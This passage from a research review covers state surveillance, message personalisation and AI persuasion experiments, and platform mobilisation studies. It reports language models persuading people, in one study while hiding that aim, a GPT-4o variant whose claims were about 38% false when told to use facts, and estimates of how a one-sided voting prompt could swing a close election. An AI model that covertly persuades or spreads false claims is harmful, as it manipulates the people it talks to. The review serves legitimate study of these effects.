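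Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system, and the number of hospital beds grew more slowly in those with cameras. The shortfall in welfare, education and agricultural spending was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so security costs alone can't explain it. But the spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase. The prefectures that finished early had won official praise, and may have had more ambitious police regardless of the system. The evidence on arrests is stronger because the cameras arrived in three waves and past arrests did not predict which counties would get them, although Xu could count only the detentions that human rights groups had heard about.

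In Xu's data, governments that learned more about individuals arrested more of them and spent less on everyone else than they otherwise would have. Muthiah and colleagues accepted that governments could abuse EMBERS's forecasts of unrest, but thought that better information about grievances might also lead rulers to address them before people protested, or even to accept a transition to democracy. A government that knows a town is angry about bus fares may lower the fares, but a list of the angriest people makes it easier to arrest those people.

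### Facial recognition and later unrest

Beraja and colleagues tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They combined 9,267 reports of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with government contracts for the technology. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, police and other security agencies there bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 when the researchers used only the differences in unrest that local weather could explain. Purchases of surveillance cameras also rose after unrest.

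Because places with more unrest buy more facial recognition, simply comparing places with and without it could make the technology seem to cause protests. The researchers therefore used the weather again. Some conditions make unrest more likely, partly because they affect how easy it is to gather. If facial recognition works, those conditions should produce less extra unrest in places that already have a lot of it:

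unrest = β₁ × technology + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × technology) + other factors

Here β₂ is the effect, in a place with an average amount of the technology, of weather that favours unrest, and β₃ is the change in that effect with each additional standard deviation of the technology. The estimates were 0.92 for β₂ and −0.23 for β₃, so one standard deviation more facial recognition reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter. The reduction was at least half when the researchers considered facial recognition and cameras together, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

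Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks did not significantly reduce the effect of the weather, so the result is less likely to merely reflect that some places are richer or better run. But the estimate for police technology alone was only on the edge of statistical significance. Only about a quarter of the events in the measure of unrest were protests, and the others included demands and threats that appeared in news reports. Places that buy more surveillance might also suppress more news, but Beraja and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result because they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive censors consider them.

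The result supports the claim that surveillance can reduce unrest, but doesn't show that anyone predicted the unrest. Police could have recognised people at one protest and visited them before the next, or people could have stayed at home because they feared the cameras. The study can't separate these explanations, and neither requires a forecast of who will protest.

### Hidden grievances and resistance

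Surveillance can also make the information it depends on less reliable. Xu accepts that arrests may lead people to hide their opinions, which would strengthen the preference falsification that Kuran described. He suggests that governments can limit this by keeping most arrests quiet. In his data, the gap in political arrests between counties with and without the pilot cameras had closed by 2017. The police may have already arrested most of the activists they wanted, which would mean that surveillance had succeeded, or the remaining activists may have learned to avoid detection, which would mean that it was failing. The number of arrests is consistent with either explanation.

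Officials can mislead their superiors too. The Xinjiang official told Human Rights Watch that he and his colleagues could not keep up with the platform's requests. When it lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields and, when he said yes, enter that everything was fine. "Nobody is doing this work properly," he said. The platform also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, which gave them a reason to fill in the form even if they had checked nothing. A model trained on those forms would learn what officials entered, which may differ from what villagers did.

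Repression may also provoke the protests it aims to prevent. Xu cites a study of Guatemala which found that police could destroy opposition groups by targeting their secret organising, but provoked more dissent when they attacked open protests. The government of Bangladesh seems to have faced the same problem, since recent state violence there was the best predictor of the next day's protests. This doesn't prove that the violence caused the protests, because police also use more force when they expect larger crowds. But the two cases suggest that surveillance is most useful to a government before a crowd has formed, when officials can still act against a few people out of public view.

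Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that constant monitoring in China makes people follow rules by leading them to watch themselves and each other. But they also argue that this effect weakens as people get used to the monitoring and learn how likely they are to be punished.

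## Experiments on messages fitted to a person's profile

A government can deter people by punishing them, but advertisers and most election campaigns have to persuade. A profile may show what someone will probably do without showing what would change their behavior. If a campaign correctly predicts that a voter is 95% likely to support its candidate, it gains almost nothing by trying to win her over.

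### Why nobody can observe one person's uplift

Uplift is the difference between two outcomes:

uplift = outcome if contacted − outcome if not contacted

A voter either gets the message or doesn't, so a campaign never sees what she would have done in the other case, however much data it holds about her.

Researchers can still measure average uplift by choosing at random whom to contact, because the contacted and uncontacted groups then differ only by the contact and by chance. If 550 of 1,000 uncontacted voters and 600 of 1,000 contacted voters support a candidate, the average uplift is 5 percentage points. But the message may have won over 50 people and put nobody off, or won over 150 and put off 100. The totals would be the same either way, and the experiment can't show which people changed their minds.

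Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't can mislead unless they were assigned at random, because people who see an advertisement for running shoes are often already looking for running shoes. Adjusting for detailed profiles doesn't reliably fix this. In 12 American advertising studies at Facebook, with 435 million observations, estimates from non-random comparisons often differed from the experimental results, even after researchers adjusted for thousands of facts about users' behaviour.

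Predicting uplift for different kinds of people takes far more data than measuring average uplift, because an analyst has to compare contacted and uncontacted people of each kind. If an experiment is just large enough to detect an average uplift of 5 points, detecting a 2.5-point difference in uplift between men and women would take about 16 times as many people. Each sex makes up only half of the sample, which doubles the variance of each estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. The difference is also half as large as the average uplift, so the estimate must be twice as precise, which multiplies the required sample by another four. Small experiments on personalisation, which changes a message to fit the person who receives it, are therefore often unreliable.

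### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017). Facebook didn't let advertisers target users by personality, so the researchers targeted them by their Likes. They used a database of people who had taken a personality test to find the Likes that were most common among introverts, such as "Stargate", or extraverts, such as "Making People Laugh". They then showed women in each audience a British beauty retailer's advertisements, designed for either introverts or extraverts. A second campaign promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness. The table gives purchases or app installations per 100,000 people reached.

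| Audience and product | Matched advertisement | Mismatched advertisement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Introverts, beauty products | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts, beauty products | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness, crossword app | 956 | 415 |
| High openness, crossword app | 478 | 537 |

Matched advertisements produced 54% more purchases and 31% more installations overall. But matching made no significant difference among people high in openness, who installed the app slightly less often after seeing the advertisement matched to them. The beauty campaign reached 3.1 million women, but only 390 of them made a purchase, so matching added about one sale for every 19,000 women reached. Matching was still worthwhile because it cut the advertising cost of each sale from nearly £13 to about £8.

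In a third campaign, Matz and colleagues promoted a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience. A gentle advertisement about winding down after a hard day brought in 15% more installations than the company's usual one, which promised "intense action". The campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from better wording, although the researchers report evidence that wording didn't explain all of it.

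Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that the campaigns had not randomly assigned people to advertisements. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's software decided which people in them saw each advertisement, partly by predicting who would respond. If the software showed the quiet advertisement mainly to introverts who often buy cosmetics, and the lively one mainly to introverts who rarely do, the quiet one would sell more even if personality made no difference.

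Matz and colleagues replied that the software was highly unlikely to explain their results. They had adjusted for age, and in the beauty campaign each audience bought more after seeing the matching advertisement. To produce that pattern, the software would have had to show the quiet advertisement to better customers among introverts and the lively one to better customers among extraverts. It could have done so, because it can learn different patterns in different audiences and uses facts that outside researchers can't see. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that an advertiser can sell more this way, but weaker evidence that the match with personality caused the extra sales.

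Meta, Facebook's owner, offers advertisers "Lift" tests, which randomly prevent some users from seeing an ad. These tests can measure the ad's effect on the people Meta's software would choose to show it to. Comparing the effects of two ads is still difficult, because the software may choose different people for each.

### Choosing among tested advertisements

How much a campaign can gain from targeting depends on how differently people respond to the same messages. Let u(g, m) be the average uplift of message m in group g, and p(g) the group's share of the audience:

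gain = Σ p(g) × max u(g, m) − max Σ p(g) × u(g, m)

The first term gives each group its best message, and the second gives everyone the message that works best on average. Suppose half of the audience are Democrats and half are Republicans, and two advertisements raise support for a policy by these numbers of points:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advertisement A | 7 | 1 | 4 |
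| Advertisement B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Best one for each party | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |

Targeting adds 1.5 points to the 4 that message A would achieve alone. If the campaign identifies party correctly for only 77% of people, the average falls to 4.7 and the gain from targeting to 0.7, less than half of what it would be with accurate profiles. If message A were better for both parties, targeting would add nothing, however accurate the profiles were.

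Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured this gain in survey experiments. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed more than 23,000 people video advertisements for an immigration bill or a universal basic income, while a control group saw only basic information. They used the results to train a machine learning model to predict which advertisements would work best for which people. They then randomly assigned more than 5,000 new participants to see the advertisement the model selected for them, the one that had worked best overall, a random one, or only the basic information.

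Targeting on a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Adding more characteristics, up to four, did not increase the gain. The gain varied greatly between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a different campaign situation. These results support targeting but give little reason to buy detailed profiles, since a campaign can often get party or age from public records.

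The method also needs experimental results, which a profile doesn't contain. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company can see who buys its goods and keep improving its targeting, but that campaigns rarely get reliable information about changes in attitudes or votes.

Many campaigns test their advertisements on survey panels. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed a complete archive of 146 such experiments from 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. It found small but meaningful differences in how persuasive the advertisements were. A campaign can benefit from these differences by showing everyone the most persuasive advertisement, without knowing anything about the people who see it.

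### Messages written for one reader

Language models make it easy to write a new message for each person. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether fitting messages to people in this way makes them more persuasive. They asked participants for demographic and political facts about themselves and passed these to GPT-4, which immediately wrote a message of about 200 words on a political issue. Some participants received a message fitted to their own profile, some received one fitted to a false profile, and others received one written without personal data. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with a control group.

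| Issue | Own profile | False profile | No profile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The general message did best on three of the four issues, though its overall lead over the fitted message could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's messages based on nine personal attributes were no more persuasive than those based on one.

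Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4's picture of what, say, a young religious Democrat believes may also have been crude, making its messages stereotyped and off-putting. Tappin and colleagues avoided this problem because they trained their model on people's measured responses, whereas GPT-4's messages relied on guesses about those responses.

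Studies that match messages to personality have had more favourable results. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies with 1,788 participants, in which messages ChatGPT had fitted to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unfitted ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a small advantage for political advertisements matched to personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three further studies in which such advertisements kept their advantage when shown with pop-up warnings.

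Some of this research asked people how persuasive they found a message, which doesn't measure whether they changed their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) therefore treats the two as separate outcomes. It cites experiments on conversations about charity in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on decisions to donate. A message that fits someone's personality may be more pleasant to read without changing their opinion.

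### Conversations with 77,000 people

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported the largest test of personalised persuasion, three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The model tried to move them towards one of 707 positions chosen in advance and balanced between left and right. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

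The researchers used personal data in three ways. The simplest was to put the participant's initial score, and their written explanation of it, into the model's instructions. The second was to train the model further on conversations accompanied by the same information and nine demographic and political facts about each participant. The third was to give all of the personal data to a reward model, a separate model that predicted how persuasive each of several candidate replies would be and picked the one with the highest prediction.

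Without personalisation, conversations moved opinion by 8.5 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No personalisation method added more than 1 point in any experiment, and other changes usually had larger effects.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---:|
| Personal data | 0.43 |
| Reward model without personal data, leading commercial models | 0.63 |
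| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model without personal data, open models | 2.32 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, when a developer adjusts the behavior of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. The developer's choices at that stage therefore mattered about eight times as much as personal data.

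The number of checkable claims in a conversation seems to explain much of the rest. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the different strategies, each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Using facts and evidence was more persuasive than storytelling or moral arguments chosen to suit the listener's values.

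Many of the extra claims were false. The newer GPT-4o's claims were 62% accurate when it was told to use facts and 78% accurate otherwise. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

Poor data probably doesn't explain the small gain from personalisation. A participant's own explanation of their opinion is more relevant than almost anything a campaign could buy from a data broker, and it contained no errors of inference. However, a model without this data could learn about the person during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds beyond that. Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage from using profiles in fixed messages, where they might matter more because the message can't adapt to a reply.

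The experiments used models available by May 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. Newer models may make better use of personal data, but they may also write better general arguments, so the difference in persuasiveness between fitted and general messages could stay small.

### Why debates with GPT-4 gave a different answer

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a much larger advantage in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). They arranged 600 online debates in which 900 participants each faced either another person or GPT-4. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, argued the side they were assigned, then rated their agreement again. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The table shows the odds that participants agreed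 more with their opponent after the debate, relative to debates between two people without personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |

The 81% compares GPT-4 using personal data with a human opponent, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly gives 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data. The plan for that paper's own experiment was to personalise the messages from every model tested, so the experiment can't measure what personalisation adds.

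Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the personal data. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives odds about 49% higher with the data, so GPT-4 with personal data would be more persuasive than GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time, excluding ties. The difference was just statistically significant (P = 0.04), which implies a confidence interval from almost no advantage to roughly double the odds.

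Salvi and colleagues ran only 150 debates for each kind of opponent, enough to detect a large effect but not one as small as 0.43 points. Small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, because an accurate estimate of a small effect would not have reached significance. People debating a human who had their personal data were, if anything, slightly less persuaded, but this result was too imprecise to show that the data made the human less persuasive.

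Differences in design may also explain some of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left it little room for facts. Knowing someone's politics or job may help more when there is room for only one argument. Many participants also had to defend a side they hadn't chosen, and in every group except the one facing GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues had people discuss their own opinions in longer conversations. Their estimate is the better guide to chatbot persuasion in general because it is far more precise and covers many more models and issues, but it doesn't rule out a larger benefit from personal data in short exchanges.

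### Five days of memories

Most of these experiments gave a model a short profile and let it use the profile only once. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested repeated use in *Tailored to you*. They had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a summary of a long questionnaire about each person's life and personality for another, and no information about the user for the third.

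People noticed the personalisation, but it had little effect. Those with a personalised chatbot felt no closer to it, and found it no more competent or useful, than the other participants did theirs. All three groups rated their chatbots more highly over the five days. In a final task, the chatbot suggested uses for a household object, and people with personalised chatbots accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. The group whose chatbot remembered them accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this was one of many comparisons and could be due to chance.

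In the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the advice, though the difference shrank over the following days. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that already seems to know someone may feel intrusive. But on the first day the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember, only instructions to personalise its replies, so the tone those instructions produced may have put people off.

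The study measured how people responded to personal advice, and they may respond differently to political persuasion. It also drew on only five days of conversation, whereas some companies hold years of messages and searches, and the effect of a record that long is unknown. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports that language models outperformed people at writing donation appeals across levels of personalisation, which again suggests that much of their persuasiveness doesn't depend on the profile.

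### From a survey to an election

Changing someone's opinion of a policy is easier than changing their vote. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing, phone calls and mail, and estimated that its average effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections was zero. They found effects in only two rare situations. Contact had an effect when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked unusually hard to identify persuadable voters. It also had an effect when campaigns contacted people long before election day and measured the result immediately, but that effect faded before the vote.

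The first exception supports the idea that finding the right people can matter. But it also depended on a candidate having an unpopular position, which good data can't supply. Party identification already predicts about nine in ten American votes, so a few more arguments can change few votes by the time of a general election.

Conversations with language models may be more persuasive. Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do, and the models relied mainly on facts and evidence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier research had compared models with campaign advertisements only indirectly, using results from older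 experiments. Its direct comparison supports the view that AI can be a powerful alternative to ordinary campaign advertising.

People in these experiments had agreed to take part, however, and a campaign affects only the voters it reaches:

change in the total = share of voters reached × average effect on them

If a campaign reaches 5% of voters and raises its candidate's support among them by 2 percentage points, her share of the whole vote rises by 0.1 points. In an election with five million voters, that is 5,000 votes. If personalisation increases the effect by about 5%, as it did in the British experiments (0.43 points on top of 8.5), it adds 250 votes. Some of the effect would also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people a month after their conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original change remained. At 40%, the campaign would keep 2,000 of the 5,000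 votes, and about 100 of the 250 added by personalisation.

A campaign that reached half of all voters with the same effect would gain a full point before any fading, so reach can matter far more than a better profile. Chatbots make it cheap to offer millions of conversations, but voters have to accept them. In 2020, most presidential advertisements on Facebook and Instagram went to the parties' own supporters, who needed little persuasion. The opponents and wavering voters a campaign most wants to persuade may also be less willing to talk to its chatbot.

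Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain to judge a description of a campaign contacting voters. The description randomly varied whether a person or a chatbot made the contact, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people found contact by a chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to decide, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. They criticised openly persuasive contact in similar ways. The chatbot had a less clear effect on whether people said they would take part. A campaign might therefore get voters to talk to its chatbot and still lose some trust among the many more voters who only hear about it.

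## Experiments on moving people to vote, sign and protest

Political scientists distinguish between persuasion, which changes people's minds, and mobilisation, which gets people who already agree to act, such as a candidate's supporters who may otherwise stay at home on election day. A campaign needs to know much less about a voter to mobilise her than to persuade her. To mobilise her, it only has to know which side she is on and give her a push that works on most people, whereas persuading her requires an argument that would change her mind, which a profile rarely reveals.

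Suppose a prompt raises turnout by t among the people who receive it, and a share s of them support the campaign's candidate. For each recipient, her lead over her rival grows by

t × s − t × (1 − s) = t(2s − 1)

If half of the people a campaign mobilises support it, the extra votes cancel out and the campaign gains nothing. If 77% do, roughly the accuracy that the Facebook Likes study implies for predicting party, the campaign gets 54% of the benefit of a perfect list of supporters. At 90%, it gets 80%. Each mobilised supporter adds one vote to the campaign's lead, half as many as a voter won over from the rival.

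### A voting message for 60 million Facebook users

On 2 November 2010, the day of the American congressional elections, Bond, Fariss and colleagues randomly assigned all adults in the United States who opened Facebook to one of three groups (*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, 2012). About 60 million people saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked the button, and pictures of up to six friends who had done so. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message.

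The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. People who saw the message with friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no message, with a standard error of 0.17 points. The message without faces had no measurable effect on turnout.

Adding the faces also made people 2.08 points more likely to click "I Voted", about five times the difference in recorded votes. Many of the extra clicks probably came from people who would have voted anyway and now wanted to announce it. Studies that rely on what people say about voting may exaggerate effects in the same way. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026), for example, measures how platform reminders affect people's intentions to vote.

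The message also affected recipients' friends. For each close friend who received it, a person became about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. Bond and colleagues defined close friends as the 20% of friendships with the most interaction on Facebook, which gave the average user about ten. Messages to other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on whether a person voted. Close friends usually know each other in person, so some of the influence may have come from offline conversations.

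Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). Campaigns were spending far more that year to get people to the polls, which usually makes any single message less effective.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct effect on turnout (points) | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Effect of each close friend who got the message (points) | 0.22 | 0.10 |
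| Average number of close friends | 10 | 5 |
| Estimated extra votes from recipients | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Estimated extra votes from their close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |

The 2012 study counted only the top tenth of friendships as close, so the effects per friend are not directly comparable. To estimate the extra votes from recipients in 2012, Jones and colleagues multiplied the direct effect by the 14.5 million recipients they had matched to voting records. They then divided by 0.4, because their records covered about 40% of the country's registered voters:

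0.0024 × 14.5 million / 0.4 = 87,000

This method assumes that the message had no effect on people whose names the researchers could not match, so the true total could be higher. But the direct effect is uncertain. In 2012 turnout was 74.08% among people who got the message and 73.91% among those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 gives the estimate of 0.24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.44. The direct gain could therefore have been anywhere from about 11,000 to 160,000 votes.

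Facebook could run both experiments without guessing anyone's politics, because it only had to know who each user's friends were and which of them had clicked the button.

### Zittrain's one-sided prompt

In The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out* (2014), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain imagined a close election in which Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, favours one candidate. Facebook shows a voting prompt to tens of millions of users, but not to those whose Likes suggest that they support the other side. Zittrain called this "digital gerrymandering".

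He did not calculate how many votes it would move, but the two experiments allow a rough estimate. Suppose a state has two million registered voters on the platform, and half support each candidate. The platform correctly identifies the preferred candidate of 77% of them and sends the prompt to the million people it labels as supporters of the candidate it favours. Of these, 770,000 support her and 230,000 support her rival.

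| | With the 2010 effects | With the 2012 effects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extra votes for the favourite from recipients | 3,000 | 1,850 |
| Extra votes for the rival from recipients | 900 | 550 |
| Net gain from recipients | 2,100 | 1,300 |
| Net gain from their close friends | 4,900 | 1,300 |
| Total net gain | 7,000 | 2,600 |

The calculation assumes that the prompt works equally well on both sides and that the rival's campaign doesn't respond. To estimate votes gained through friends, it uses the experiments' ratio of indirect to direct votes and assumes that three quarters of close friends share a recipient's politics. It also assumes that friends respond even if they never see the prompt. The experiments offer little evidence for or against this last assumption, because nearly everyone in them received the message.

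Either total would have been enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. But in an election with two million voters, a lead of one percentage point is 20,000 votes, which is more than the prompt could overcome. A one-sided prompt could therefore decide only a very close election, and the platform would have to know in advance where the race would be that close or send the prompt everywhere.

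Zittrain argued that such a scheme would be hard to detect. People have no neutral version of their feed to compare with the one they see, and the people with the most reason to complain would not know that the prompt existed. A turnout difference of 0.4 points would not look suspicious either. He thought the strongest deterrent was that users might leave in anger if they found out.

However, he opposed a legal ban, because the American constitution protects companies' right to choose what they present. He preferred tax breaks or legal immunities for companies that agreed to act as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of a doctor or lawyer. Such companies would promise not to personalise content to serve their own ideology and to let users see their feeds without personalisation.

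### AI conversations and real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, on causes such as electoral reform, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then talked to a language model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group talked to a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. Conversations lasted about seven minutes.

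Afterwards, everyone could go to a separate page and sign the petition with their name and email address. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed every step. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026). In the first experiment, participants also gave the organisation behind the petition about £0.08 more from their bonus.

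The second experiment compared eight strategies, none of which relied on a profile of the participant.

| Strategy | Increase in signing (points) |
|---|---:|
| All the others combined, as the model saw fit | 23.7 |
| Planning when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Moving from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

Facts were the most persuasive approach in the earlier British experiments on opinions. Here they were again among the best at raising support for the petition, but they were the worst of the eight approaches at getting people to sign it. In both experiments, the versions of the conversation that people said they learned most from also changed opinions most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The correlations between reported learning and the effect on signing were slightly negative and not significant.

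Hackenburg and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). These correlations alone are weak evidence. The second is based on only eight strategies, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The contrast between facts and the other strategies is stronger evidence.

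The best explanation seems to be that the conversations affected different people in different ways. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. A campaign that wants signatures would therefore benefit from sending its chatbot to known supporters, and it can identify many of them with ordinary support scores. However, this pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers identified supporters by asking them. A campaign that had to infer support would include some people who disagreed.

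A campaign could expect these effects only among people who agreed to talk to its chatbot. Participants were paid about £12 an hour, and few voters would give it seven minutes unpaid. If a campaign invited 100,000 supporters and 2% accepted, an effect of 19.7 points would bring in about 390 extra signatures. The Facebook message had a far smaller effect on each person, but it reached 60 million people, who did not have to agree to take part. Participants in the chatbot experiment may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to sign. Signing takes a minute and came straight after the conversation, whereas a voter has to remember her intention until election day and then leave the house.

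### Telling students how many others would march

Organisers often try to mobilise people by telling them that many others are coming. Threshold models, in which people join once enough others have, imply that this should work. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on 1,234 students at a Hong Kong university before the annual democracy march of 1 July 2016.

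A week before the march, the students said whether they planned to go and guessed how many of the others planned to. About 17% planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two thirds of the students this figure. Learning it raised expectations among students who had guessed too low and lowered them among those who had guessed too high. Two weeks later, all the students reported whether they had marched. The numbers of marchers in the table are calculated from the percentages that Cantoni and colleagues report.

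| Earlier guess | Told the true figure? | Students | Marched |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Too low | No | 288 | 10 (3.5%) |
| Too low | Yes | 585 | 8 (1.4%) |
| Too high | No | 113 | 1 (0.9%) |
| Too high | Yes | 248 | 18 (7.3%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more people planned to go than they had guessed, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. This is the opposite of what threshold models predict. If the researchers had ignored the students' guesses, they would have seen almost no effect, because 3.1% of the students who were told how many people planned to go marched, compared with 2.7% of the others.

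Only 37 students marched, so the effect sizes are very uncertain. The rise of 6.4 points among students who had guessed too high is statistically significant, but the fall of 2.1 points among the others is not significant at the usual 5% level. Students also reported their own attendance. To check whether students concealed sensitive opinions, Cantoni and colleagues compared answers to direct questions with results from a method that hid each person's answer. Students understated their support for political violence but were open about supporting independence for Hong Kong, so they probably had little reason to lie about a peaceful march.

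The researchers suggest three reasons for the result. Students may have felt less needed if many others were going. They also expected a large march to be more likely to provoke a crackdown. Finally, joining a small march may be a better way to show commitment, since the students who went after learning that the march would be smaller than expected had friends with more extreme views than other marchers did.

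These reasons may not apply everywhere. The march was part of a long-running movement in a city that still protected basic rights of protest, so a student who stayed at home could go the next year. Cantoni and colleagues think that large numbers may attract people to a single uprising that will either remove a dictator or fail. An organiser would therefore need to know what people expect others to do and whether large numbers would encourage or deter them, and political profiles contain neither.

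The students' stated plans also predicted attendance at the march poorly. Although 17% had planned to go, only 3% went. The students had expected about 140,000 people across Hong Kong to march, but 26,000 did. One possible reason for the low turnout is that the march's planned leader, a bookseller whom mainland authorities had detained, withdrew that morning because he feared for his safety.

Attending a protest can have lasting effects. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2020), researchers gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students incentives that led some of them to join one protest. These students were more likely to attend a protest a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed.

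### Changing what people saw before the 2020 election

Campaigns on Facebook and Instagram also try to mobilise supporters more than to persuade opponents. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) found that 46% of the presidential advertisements shown to a group of Facebook users in the last weeks of the 2020 campaign asked for donations, while 26% tried to persuade. Between 73% and 90% of the presidential advertisements, depending on the definition used, were "list-targeted", meaning that the advertiser supplied a list of people or of visitors to its website, or asked Facebook to find users similar to them.

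The study was part of a collaboration between Meta and academics who had the final say over the analysis. For six weeks, the researchers removed all political advertisements from some users' feeds and only the list-targeted ones from others'. The samples of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users included control groups who saw the usual advertisements. On Facebook, the average user in the control group saw about 23 political advertisements a week. Removing all political advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, donations, opinions of the candidates or any other main outcome, and neither did removing only the list-targeted ones.

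This is good evidence against large effects, but the experiment could have missed small ones that matter in a close race. It could rule out only effects on turnout above about 0.7 percentage points, so an effect as large as the Facebook message's 0.39 points could have gone unnoticed. (The paper gives the limit as 0.0069 "percentage points", which appears to be a proportion.) The results also can't exclude a gain of up to 30 net votes per $1,000 spent, compared with an earlier study's estimate of about six for television advertising. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the advertisements may still have been worth buying because they were cheap.

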